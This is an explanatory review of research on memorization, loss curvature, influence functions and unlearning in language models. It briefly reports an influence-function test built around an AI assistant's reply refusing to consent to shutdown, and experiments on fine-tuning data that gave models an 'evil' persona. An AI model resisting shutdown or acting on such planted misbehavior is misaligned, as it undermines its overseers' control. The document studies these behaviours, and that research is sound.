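A slight disturbance is more likely to change an answer that a model has memorized than one that follows from a general pattern. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) used this idea to score each training image by the curvature of the loss with respect to its pixels, not the network's weights. They added a small random pattern to the image, measured how much the slopes of the loss changed, and averaged the squared change over several patterns and all training epochs.

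This takes one training run, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks to calculate their memorization scores. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean they were proportional. An older method, which measured curvature in a single direction at the end of training, reached only 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

The score also helps find wrong labels. When Garg and colleagues mislabeled 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a mislabeled image had a higher score than a correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the figure was 90.9%, and an existing method based on how soon a network forgets an example did better.

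Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved that, under certain assumptions, curvature limits how high Feldman's score can be:

mem ≤ curvature / L + c

Here L is the largest possible loss, the curvature comes from a model trained without the example, and c is the same for every example. High curvature therefore allows memorization but does not prove it. The limit can also be too loose to be useful, because c grows with the size of the dataset unless the training algorithm's errors shrink fast enough. With 50,000 examples, a generalization error of 0.1% of L would add about 200 to c, but a memorization score cannot exceed 1. The score's practical support comes from experiments in which Ravikumar and colleagues found the roughly linear relationship that the formula suggests.

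Studies of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, give other reasons to be cautious about using curvature. According to *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026), part of an image can have high curvature just because it is simple, so the paper's method subtracts a baseline to isolate memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature can indicate when a model starts to memorize during training, but not how often it copies a particular image.

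### Sharp for one example, flat on average

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to remove memorized content from a trained model by deleting the directions in weight space with the lowest curvature. This seems to contradict the finding that memorized examples have high curvature.

A direction used for memorized content can look flat because the method averages curvature over many examples. Suppose a model uses one direction to recite a single passage. The direction has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999 passages in a sample, so its average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Another direction supports a procedure that the model applies to every passage. Its curvature is only 1 for each passage, but its average is also 1, ten times that of the first direction.

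This works only if different memorized passages use different directions. If 50 of the 1,000 passages used the same direction with a curvature of 100, that direction's average curvature would be 5, and the method would keep it. The same would happen if one memorized passage appeared 50 times in the sample.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) supports the general picture by linking memorization to directions that have little in common with the main patterns in the data, but it acknowledges that verbatim memorization in language models may also involve other mechanisms. Garg and colleagues' experiments also provide only indirect support, because they measured curvature with respect to pixels.

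### Finding and removing the flattest components

The full Hessian of a large model is too large to store. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 1,900 trillion entries. The researchers instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices per layer. For this layer, they would have 137 million entries in total. Influence functions for large models, which estimate the effect of individual training documents, use the same approximation.

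K-FAC takes advantage of a simple fact about how a layer learns. For one token, the slope of the loss for the weight that connects input i to output j is

slope = aᵢ × gⱼ

where aᵢ is the activity of the input and gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. K-FAC treats the activities and the output slopes as unrelated, so it can average them separately:

curvature table ≈ G ⊗ A, with A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

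The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one table multiplies every entry of the other. The result approximates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights and substitutes for the Hessian.

The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on a random sample of its training text and record the activities and output slopes in the layers to be edited. To calculate the slopes, draw each "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, so that the text needs no labels.
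2. Calculate A and G, and find the eigenvectors of each.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights as a sum of components, each of which pairs an eigenvector of A with one of G. A component's curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
4. Sort the components by curvature. Keep the sharpest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if A has eigenvalues 5 and 0.5, and G has eigenvalues 2 and 0.2, then the four components have curvatures of 10, 1, 1 and 0.1. The first accounts for 83% of the total, so an edit that keeps the fewest components needed to reach 60% would remove the other three.

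### What a language model forgets

The researchers applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that switches off individual weights to make a model forget a given set of passages. The other method, based on singular value decomposition (SVD), removes the weaker components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature.

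They tested all three on passages from the training data and on historical quotations. BalancedSubnet had trained on other passages from that data but not on any quotations. The table shows the percentage of texts that the model completed exactly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
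|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The curvature edit suppressed many quotations that nobody had selected for removal, while BalancedSubnet mostly did not. This suggests that memorized texts share something a method can target without a list of the texts. But SVD worked almost as well, so the result does not show that curvature was essential. The gap between SVD and the curvature edit was larger in a model with 1 billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived SVD.

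The edit also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 means the model needs about 0.26 more bits to encode each token. BalancedSubnet increased perplexity slightly more, but it changed the ranking of the ten most likely next tokens less.

The edit's side effects may arise partly because it affects every token, while recall matters for only some. In a memorized sentence giving a phone number, the digits depend on recall but the word "is" before them does not. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared the probabilities that models gave each token with those from reference models that had seen less of the same text. The 10% of tokens where the models had the largest advantage accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive advantage, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers therefore correct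 a model's internal activity only when it resembles the activity at such tokens.

The model could still reproduce some memorized text after the curvature edit. It reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens of each passage when given the original prompts, and 13.3 when the prompts began or ended at different points. It also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly for at least the first few words, but failed to continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

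### Which abilities survive

Goodfire describes the effects on other tasks as a spectrum from recitation to logical reasoning. The edited model's accuracy was 95 to 106% of the original on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It was 74 to 86% of the original on factual questions without such a text, and 66 to 74% on mathematics that relied heavily on arithmetic.

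The table gives some of the individual scores, in percent:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |

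The improvement on true-or-false expressions could be chance, since it is about 12 questions out of 250. The loss in arithmetic is much larger, and the model's written solutions show where it occurs. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly added these to get 260, but the edited model got 220.

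The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. The researchers tested 26 kinds of fact and ranked them by how often they appear in training text. The ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data. Accuracy barely changed for some of the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for one of the rarest, a company's chief executive. Feldman's theory would predict this pattern if the edit removed stored examples.

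But the decline in factual knowledge varied across tests. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the edited model kept 95% of its accuracy in history and 74% in chemistry. Accuracy in chemistry may have fallen more partly because the questions involve more calculation. A model can also pick the right answer from a list even when it could not have produced that answer unprompted.

### Wrong image labels

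Goodfire also tested the edit on vision transformers, image classifiers with a design similar to language models. The researchers trained them with random labels on 10% of the training images. Before the edit, the network gave these images their random label 81.6% of the time. Afterward it did so 3.5% of the time, and it gave the true label 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

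The network had therefore learned a procedure that could classify most of the mislabeled images correctly, but the memorized labels had overridden it, much as in the models Du and colleagues trained on false sums. SVD also reduced the rate at which the network produced the random labels to 3.5%, but it recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images. On this task, curvature separated the memorized labels from the learned procedure better than component strength alone.

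### Why does arithmetic suffer?

The drop in arithmetic performance has two main explanations. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few texts require. Goodfire compares the result with people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables, but the experiment fits both explanations. If one passage in 1,000 requires addition, a direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others has an average curvature of 0.1, whether it stores a sum or helps to calculate one.

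The researchers also found that simple arithmetic activated the flat components more, relative to the sharp ones, than ordinary text did. This helps explain why arithmetic performance dropped, but it doesn't show what the flat components do.

Other research has found that language models have mechanisms for doing arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence that the models represent numbers partly as repeating waves, similar to the circles in the small networks that learned modular addition, and that they use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. A model that had only memorized a list of sums would not need this structure.

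Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied arithmetic in three Llama 3 models. Earlier work had found that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which different neurons carry out. One neuron might respond when the result is between 150 and 180, and another when it is a multiple of 5. Switching off such neurons badly damaged arithmetic but had much less effect on many other abilities, so these neurons seem to be used mainly for arithmetic.

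Naganna and colleagues found that a small set of these neurons was active whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or computer code. For problems that a model solved in one format but not another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. This is evidence against the model having memorized each sum as a separate piece of text. However, the model could still be using a stored table that works with all three formats, and the copied activity may have contained the finished answer.

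A model that represents numbers well may still lack a general procedure for arithmetic. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports on a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digit of each of the two numbers from the model's internal state, but could barely read the last digit of their sum. The paper concludes that a model can learn arithmetic that works near its training examples without learning a rule that extends beyond them.

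The evidence seems to favor narrowly used machinery over a list of complete sums. But a set of many small rules, each of which works only for certain numbers, partly resembles a lookup table. A better test would compare sums that appear in the training data with equally difficult ones that do not. If the original model could solve the absent sums and the edited model could not, the edit must have damaged a learned procedure. This test is possible in principle because OLMo's training data are public.

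### Exact calculations in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without the K-FAC approximation. They trained image classifiers small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, so that the network had to memorize them.

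Keeping only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer left the network close to its best accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept, so the method did not separate the two. The method therefore depends on choosing the right layers.

In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they calculated the Fisher information from only the correctly labeled photographs, the sharpest directions favored the true labels. Including the mislabeled photographs weakened the separation in some later layers and eliminated it for the network as a whole. This is a problem in practice because a developer may not know which examples to leave out.

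The simple averaging account also fits the noise images better than the photographs with wrong labels. In the first layer, ordinary photographs contributed mostly to the sharpest directions and noise images mostly to the flattest, but photographs with wrong labels contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion as correctly labeled ones. Memorized examples can also share directions. When Bernstein and colleagues removed nine directions that mattered for a single noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, with almost no effect on photographs.

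They also applied the method to a small transformer that had to work out a hidden formula from examples in its prompt. Early in training it could do this for new formulas, but it later memorized the formulas in its training set and got worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance, but removing them from any other layer made the model worse.

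### How useful features get lost

To explain when such an edit helps, Bernstein and colleagues analyzed a linear model. Each training example has r features that help to predict the label and d random numbers that act as a barcode. Some labels are wrong, and the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors. If one deletes the part of the model that reads the barcodes, the expected squared error on new examples falls by

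variance of the label errors × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 200 barcode numbers, the reduction is about a quarter of the variance.

But a real edit has to find the barcodes by their low curvature. In this model, it can separate a useful feature from the barcodes only if the feature's variance is greater than

1 + √(d / (n − r))

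where 1 is the variance of each barcode number. In the example, the threshold is about 1.45. A feature with a variance of 1.2 would be useful for prediction, but removing the flattest directions would remove part of it together with the barcodes. With 100,000 training examples, the threshold falls to about 1.04, and the edit could keep the feature. If few labels are wrong, the gain from removing barcodes can be smaller than the loss of weak features, and then it is best to remove nothing.

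These experiments used small networks, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may differ in larger ones. The choice of layers in the OLMo tests is also unexplained. The curvature edit needs no list of passages to forget, but the researchers used passages they knew the model had memorized to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove. They do not claim the edit erases memories completely, and they expect further training could bring some back.

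### Is a widely used component a skill?

Average curvature reflects both how many inputs depend on a direction and how strongly they depend on it. A learned procedure that applies to nearly all text will have high average curvature, but so can stored content that helps predict many documents. The edited language model could still name the largest cities of countries, although no general rule predicts them. A license notice that occurs thousands of times in the training data might survive the edit for the same reason.

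Conversely, the edit may remove a rare skill, because a procedure looks flat when only a few documents in the sample use it. For example, a procedure for converting dates from an ancient calendar might rarely be used in the sample but work for any date, including ones the model had never seen. Mechanisms shared by many inputs are therefore often skills, but the two categories are not the same.

The result also depends on the sample of text. If arithmetic appeared in one passage in 20 instead of one in 1,000, the direction with a curvature of 100 would average 5 instead of 0.1. A developer could probably protect arithmetic by including more of it, though this would also protect any memorized content that repeatedly appeared in the added text.

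Deleting everything in flat directions is too blunt a way to remove dangerous knowledge, because a rarely used method for making a weapon and a rarely used method for making a medicine could have equally low curvature. Developers can instead measure curvature on text that the model should still handle well, and restrict their changes to directions that are flat for that text. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC in this way to edit language models. *CurvDelta* (2026) does something similar for unlearning. Its changes removed more of the unwanted knowledge, and did less damage to other abilities, than changes restricted to the same number of sharp or random directions. In these methods, the developer's choice of data determines what to remove, and low curvature indicates where changes will do little harm. The methods can protect a rare skill only if the text used to measure curvature includes it.

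## Which training documents lie behind facts, and which behind procedures?

When a language model applies a procedure, it seems to rely on many training documents that help with all similar questions, whereas the documents that matter for recalling a fact differ from one fact to the next. Most of the evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training document were given more or less weight. Experiments that retrain models without selected text support the finding about procedures. However, much of the text that influences a model's recall of a fact does not state that fact.

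### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have approximated this for image classifiers by retraining on random subsets, but training a large language model even once can cost millions of dollars. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the contribution using only the finished model.

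The derivation starts with a model at the lowest point of its average training loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. If one document then counts slightly more, its loss adds a small slope, and the weights move to a new lowest point. They move further in flat directions than in sharply curved ones, so the distance in each direction is proportional to the document's slope divided by the curvature. Multiplying this distance by the slope of the loss on a particular answer gives the effect on that answer:

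influence = sum over directions of (document's slope × answer's slope / curvature)

The directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian. A positive score means that training more on the document would make the answer more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much adding one more copy of the document would change the answer's log-probability. Removing a copy would have the opposite effect.

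For example, suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the answer has slopes of 1 and 0.5. A document with slopes of 2 and 0 gets a score of 1 × 2/10 = 0.2. A document with slopes of 0 and 0.2 gets 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 = 1. The second document has five times the influence despite its smaller slope, because the rest of the training data constrains the weights only weakly along the direction with low curvature.

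Real language models do not meet the assumptions, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to large language models. They add a small constant to every curvature so that flat directions do not produce enormous scores. The resulting scores estimate how the finished model would change if one adjusted it to predict the document slightly better, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its weights far. They no longer estimate the effect of full retraining.

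Grosse and colleagues expect such a local estimate to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization in grokking. This is a serious limitation here, because small networks acquire procedures through these changes.

Another problem is the amount of computation required. A version of K-FAC makes the curvature manageable to compute, but calculating the slopes for every training document would still take about as much computation as training the model. The researchers therefore searched only a fraction of the training data and analyzed only the feed-forward layers.

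### Two patterns of influence

Suppose a model correctly gives the year a library opened. No general rule implies the year, so the model probably learned it from documents about that library. Those documents should have little effect on the model's answers about other libraries.

Now suppose the model calculates the slope of the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), which is (47 − 28)/(74 − 93) = −1. A document that works through the same calculation for two other points trains the same procedure, so it should help with every question of this type, even if it contains neither the answer nor any of the four coordinates. Any one such document should matter little, because many others teach the same method.

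Grosse and colleagues found signs of both patterns in models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorizing a handful of them. The most influential passages also became more abstract as models grew. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared little with this reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal wants its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

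Yet a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the wrong order. For example, a passage that names George Washington before mentioning the first president would barely help a model complete "The first President of the United States was". A stored sequence of words would behave like this, whereas someone who understood the fact could use it in either direction.

### Comparing facts with calculations

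*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Laura Ruis and colleagues, compares the two patterns. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slopes of lines. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of reasoning problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them right.

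For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents, each 512 tokens long, by their influence on the model's whole answer, including its written steps. To compare long answers with short ones, they divided the scores by the amount of information in the answer.

A document that strongly influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same mathematical type. There was no such correlation between most factual questions, or between different types of calculation. The correlation was strongest for the line questions in the larger model.

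Statistical significance means little here, since with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly significant. Control questions are a more informative comparison. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", which looks like the line questions but requires no calculation. The control questions mostly showed no correlation. Some of the correlation between real line questions came from the similar layout of the written steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

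Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Their influence varied more between factual questions, probably because the sample happened to include an important document for some facts but not others.

For each question, Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. They used keywords and a larger language model to find possible matches, which they checked by hand. For the line questions, they also looked for documents that demonstrated the method.

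| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 2 questions | none |
| Line questions with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. The smaller model's lists contained two reasoning answers, and in both cases the steps were in separate documents.

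The documents that demonstrated the method included a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice question about the formula. In the larger model, eight of these documents accounted for 51 appearances in the top 100 lists. The same documents reappeared for different questions, as one would expect if the model had learned a shared procedure from them.

### Code and the limits of a sample

Code was common among the documents that most influenced reasoning. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied about ten times as many of these documents as expected from its share of the training data. Other code sources supplied about twice as many as expected from their share.

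But code was also overrepresented among documents with strongly negative scores, which made the answers less likely. So the rankings show that code is closely connected to these calculations, but not that more code would improve them. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model with a different amount of code in its training data.

The near-absence of answers to reasoning questions from the top documents is limited evidence against retrieval, because a document can only rank highly if it is in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3. This is good evidence that the model was not just retrieving those steps. For the line questions and equations, the search found only three such steps in total. The numbers in those questions rarely recur, so their answers would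 be missing from the top documents whether or not the model relied on retrieval.

The sample may also have missed rare documents that matter a great deal for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the top documents in the sample were clearly relevant and simple arithmetic is common in training data.

Contrary to expectation, the highest-ranked documents in the larger model accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. The result could also be noise, since the top document for one reasoning question was unrelated to the question.

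They also checked their scoring method by retraining, although only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Its accuracy was 57% when they retrained it without 2,000 randomly chosen examples, and 38% when they retrained it without the 2,000 most influential ones. The scores had therefore identified examples that mattered, but this does not show that the rankings of pretraining documents are equally reliable.

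### Text that supports a fact without stating it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by searching all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. They tested 5,415 facts and compared influence scores with BM25, a standard keyword search. They measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

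| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages with high influence scores did more to make the model give the right answer. Many of the high-influence passages contained only part of the fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about another man named Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital, Addis Ababa, which was correct.

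This comparison somewhat favors influence scores, because they are designed to predict something close to the effect of one extra training step. It also shows which passages would change the finished model, which may not be the ones it learned the fact from. If the model learned a common fact early in training, the gradient of its loss on that fact may be almost zero by the end.

Passages that stated the fact moved up the influence ranking as models got larger and were trained on more text. Results from small models may therefore exaggerate the importance of text that doesn't state the fact.

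### Removing the evidence and retraining

To test influence functions properly, one needs to know which text a model learned something from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, arranged this as follows:

1. Separate the training sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact from all the others.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the chosen ones.
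3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
4. Check whether influence scores for these questions pick out the chosen sentences.

They used small models with GPT-2's design, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and compared three ways of approximating the curvature. They scored each sentence by how much more it supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. The table shows the highest share of chosen sentences among the top ten.

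| Pattern or fact | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
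| Facts, in freely licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | the same | 26% |

The method may have worked even where the share was low, because many of the other sentences were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach a model that a pronoun has to match its noun. A keyword search found reflexive pronouns in all ten of its top sentences, but only because it could look for words such as "himself".

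The figures for facts are also far above chance. If 50 of 5 million sentences support a fact, then on average 0.001% of a random selection would support it. Still, most of the influential sentences did not state the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

The scoring method may explain part of this. It adjusts for the size of each sentence's gradient to keep long sentences from dominating, but this favors very short ones. About 22% of the top-scoring sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

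Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points with the freely licensed text and 3.2 with Wikipedia. The researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, as well as sentences that named just one if that entity was not too common. This suggests that a model can often get a fact right without text that states it, for example by guessing a common answer. (The test offered about 32 options per question on average.)

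However, the net figures understate how many answers changed. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660. The model trained without the supporting sentences got 261 of those wrong, about 40%, but got about 160 others right that the full model had missed. Some of these gains came from removing wrong options. For instance, without the sentences about Warsaw, the model could more easily choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair of models for each setting, so chance differences between the two training runs may also explain some of the gains and losses.

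### Learning grammar from indirect examples

Grammar is a good test of procedures because a model has to apply the same rule to sentences it has never seen. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns to find which sentences teach a rule without being examples of it. They used hand-written filters to exclude direct examples of each pattern. From the remaining sentences, they took the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the training text, and retrained five small models without those 60,000.

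For every pattern and every model, removing the indirect examples lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones, perhaps because other direct examples remained.

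The indirect sentences often shared part of a pattern's structure. For example, one test required the model to choose "themselves" after a subject containing a relative clause. An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause.

The effect was also mostly specific to the pattern whose indirect sentences were removed: accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 points on another. Patterns from the same grammatical category shared an average of 11.7% of their indirect sentences, compared with 5.8% for patterns from different categories. Ruis and colleagues found similar sharing within each type of calculation, but here retraining confirmed that the documents mattered.

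The models had only 67 million weights, and they tended to lose the most accuracy on patterns they had barely learned. The experiment also tested large groups of sentences, so it does not show that any individual sentence's score is accurate.

### From one answer to a concept

An influence score depends on the wording of a particular answer, which may be one reason so many top documents share only a name or a phrase with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a document's effect on a concept inside the model. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's internal activity, and replaces the slope of the loss on an answer in the influence formula with the slope of the activity along this direction.

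The method was tested on four fine-tuning datasets that made models behave badly. Each was half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The concept was an "evil" persona. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the evil behavior more effectively than doing the same with scores from ordinary influence functions.

One answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. With the concept direction, the top examples were about subjects such as criminality and oppression.

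Calculating these scores for 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes, roughly as long as with ordinary influence functions. A simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, took less than a minute. It often worked well but sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples, such as math solutions with deliberate mistakes, looked very different from the behavior they caused.

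The same idea could make the comparison between recall and reasoning more precise. Researchers could look for documents that strengthen a model's internal representation of a calculation, regardless of the numbers used or how the steps are laid out. They would first need a direction that reliably represents the calculation, and Nabi's results suggest that such a direction can change with further training. Kowal and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data, so it is also unclear how well the method would work for pretraining data.

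### Which conclusions hold up?

Ruis and colleagues' best-supported conclusion is that a model's answers to similar reasoning questions depend on many of the same documents. The control questions make it unlikely that superficial similarity explains most of this pattern. The grammar experiments show that documents chosen in this way can affect performance on new examples of a rule, although with much smaller models and a different kind of procedure.

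The conclusion that models do not simply retrieve answers to reasoning questions also seems right for simple arithmetic, where relevant steps were in the sample but did not rank highly. The evidence is weaker for the other calculations. A model may also use different methods for different questions, and the researchers note that models can memorize answers to problems that occur often enough in the training data.

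Different facts seem to depend on different documents, but those documents often provide only associations between names, places and likely answers. Even in the original study, the top 500 documents lacked the answer to 45% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one. A correct factual answer may therefore combine stored content with a general way of guessing.

The claim that models rely less on each individual document when they reason is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by retraining a large model. The claim depends on which documents were sampled and on the size of the influence scores, which is harder to estimate than their ranking.

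These results suggest that a model can sometimes still give a fact after the documents that state it are removed from its training data, and that removing a few demonstrations of a procedure may have even less effect if many other documents teach it. A developer can use an influence ranking to look for other documents to remove, but would still have to retrain the model to check whether removing them worked.

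A stronger test would use a model with billions of weights and public training data, such as OLMo 2. Researchers could rank all its training documents for a set of line questions, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain the model. If those documents teach a procedure, accuracy should fall on line questions with new numbers but not on unrelated facts. Removing the top documents for one fact should affect that fact and few others. Researchers would also need to remove random documents for comparison and repeat the training several times, because chance alone can change which facts a model learns.

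Researchers could run a test that takes less compute by adding invented facts and procedures to the training data and varying how many documents teach each one. They would then know which documents the model could have learned each one from, and could check whether influence functions find those documents. They would have to repeat the test at several model sizes, since larger models seem to learn from more abstractly related text.

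## Can dangerous knowledge be removed after training without losing general ability?

Developers can sometimes make a trained model fail test questions about a dangerous subject while its average score on general exams barely changes. But the model may still have the knowledge, and in recent experiments most unlearning methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it. Unlearning also damages harmless knowledge, especially of related subjects. The damage seems smaller when a model represents the dangerous subject separately from everything else.

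### Facts, procedures and general reasoning

A dangerous capability, such as helping someone develop a weapon, combines specific facts, procedures from a particular field and general reasoning. A harmless task such as repairing an antique clock combines the same three things. The repairer needs facts about that clock, such as the size of its mainspring, and clockmaking procedures, such as how to take a movement apart and find a fault. The repairer also needs the general ability to plan the work and notice when something has gone wrong.

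Specific facts are probably the easiest knowledge to remove. Different facts seem to depend on different training documents, and the curvature edit erased many rare facts with little effect on logical reasoning. But a model can use the same neuron for unrelated facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the question is about a well-known password-cracking tool or the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model forget the tool would also weaken its knowledge of the Gospel. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

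General reasoning is the hardest part to remove selectively, because a model can use the same ability to plan harmless and harmful experiments. Removing that ability would make the model useless for both.

The evidence is mixed on whether a particular field's procedures can be removed separately. The curvature edit damaged arithmetic, which suggests that some procedures use their own mechanisms. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that the internal organization of models makes it hard to remove capabilities precisely. Much depends on whether the dangerous work involves a procedure that harmless work does not. If chemists plan the synthesis of a medicine and a poison in the same way, a developer cannot remove the procedure for one without removing it for the other, and can only target the facts about the poison.

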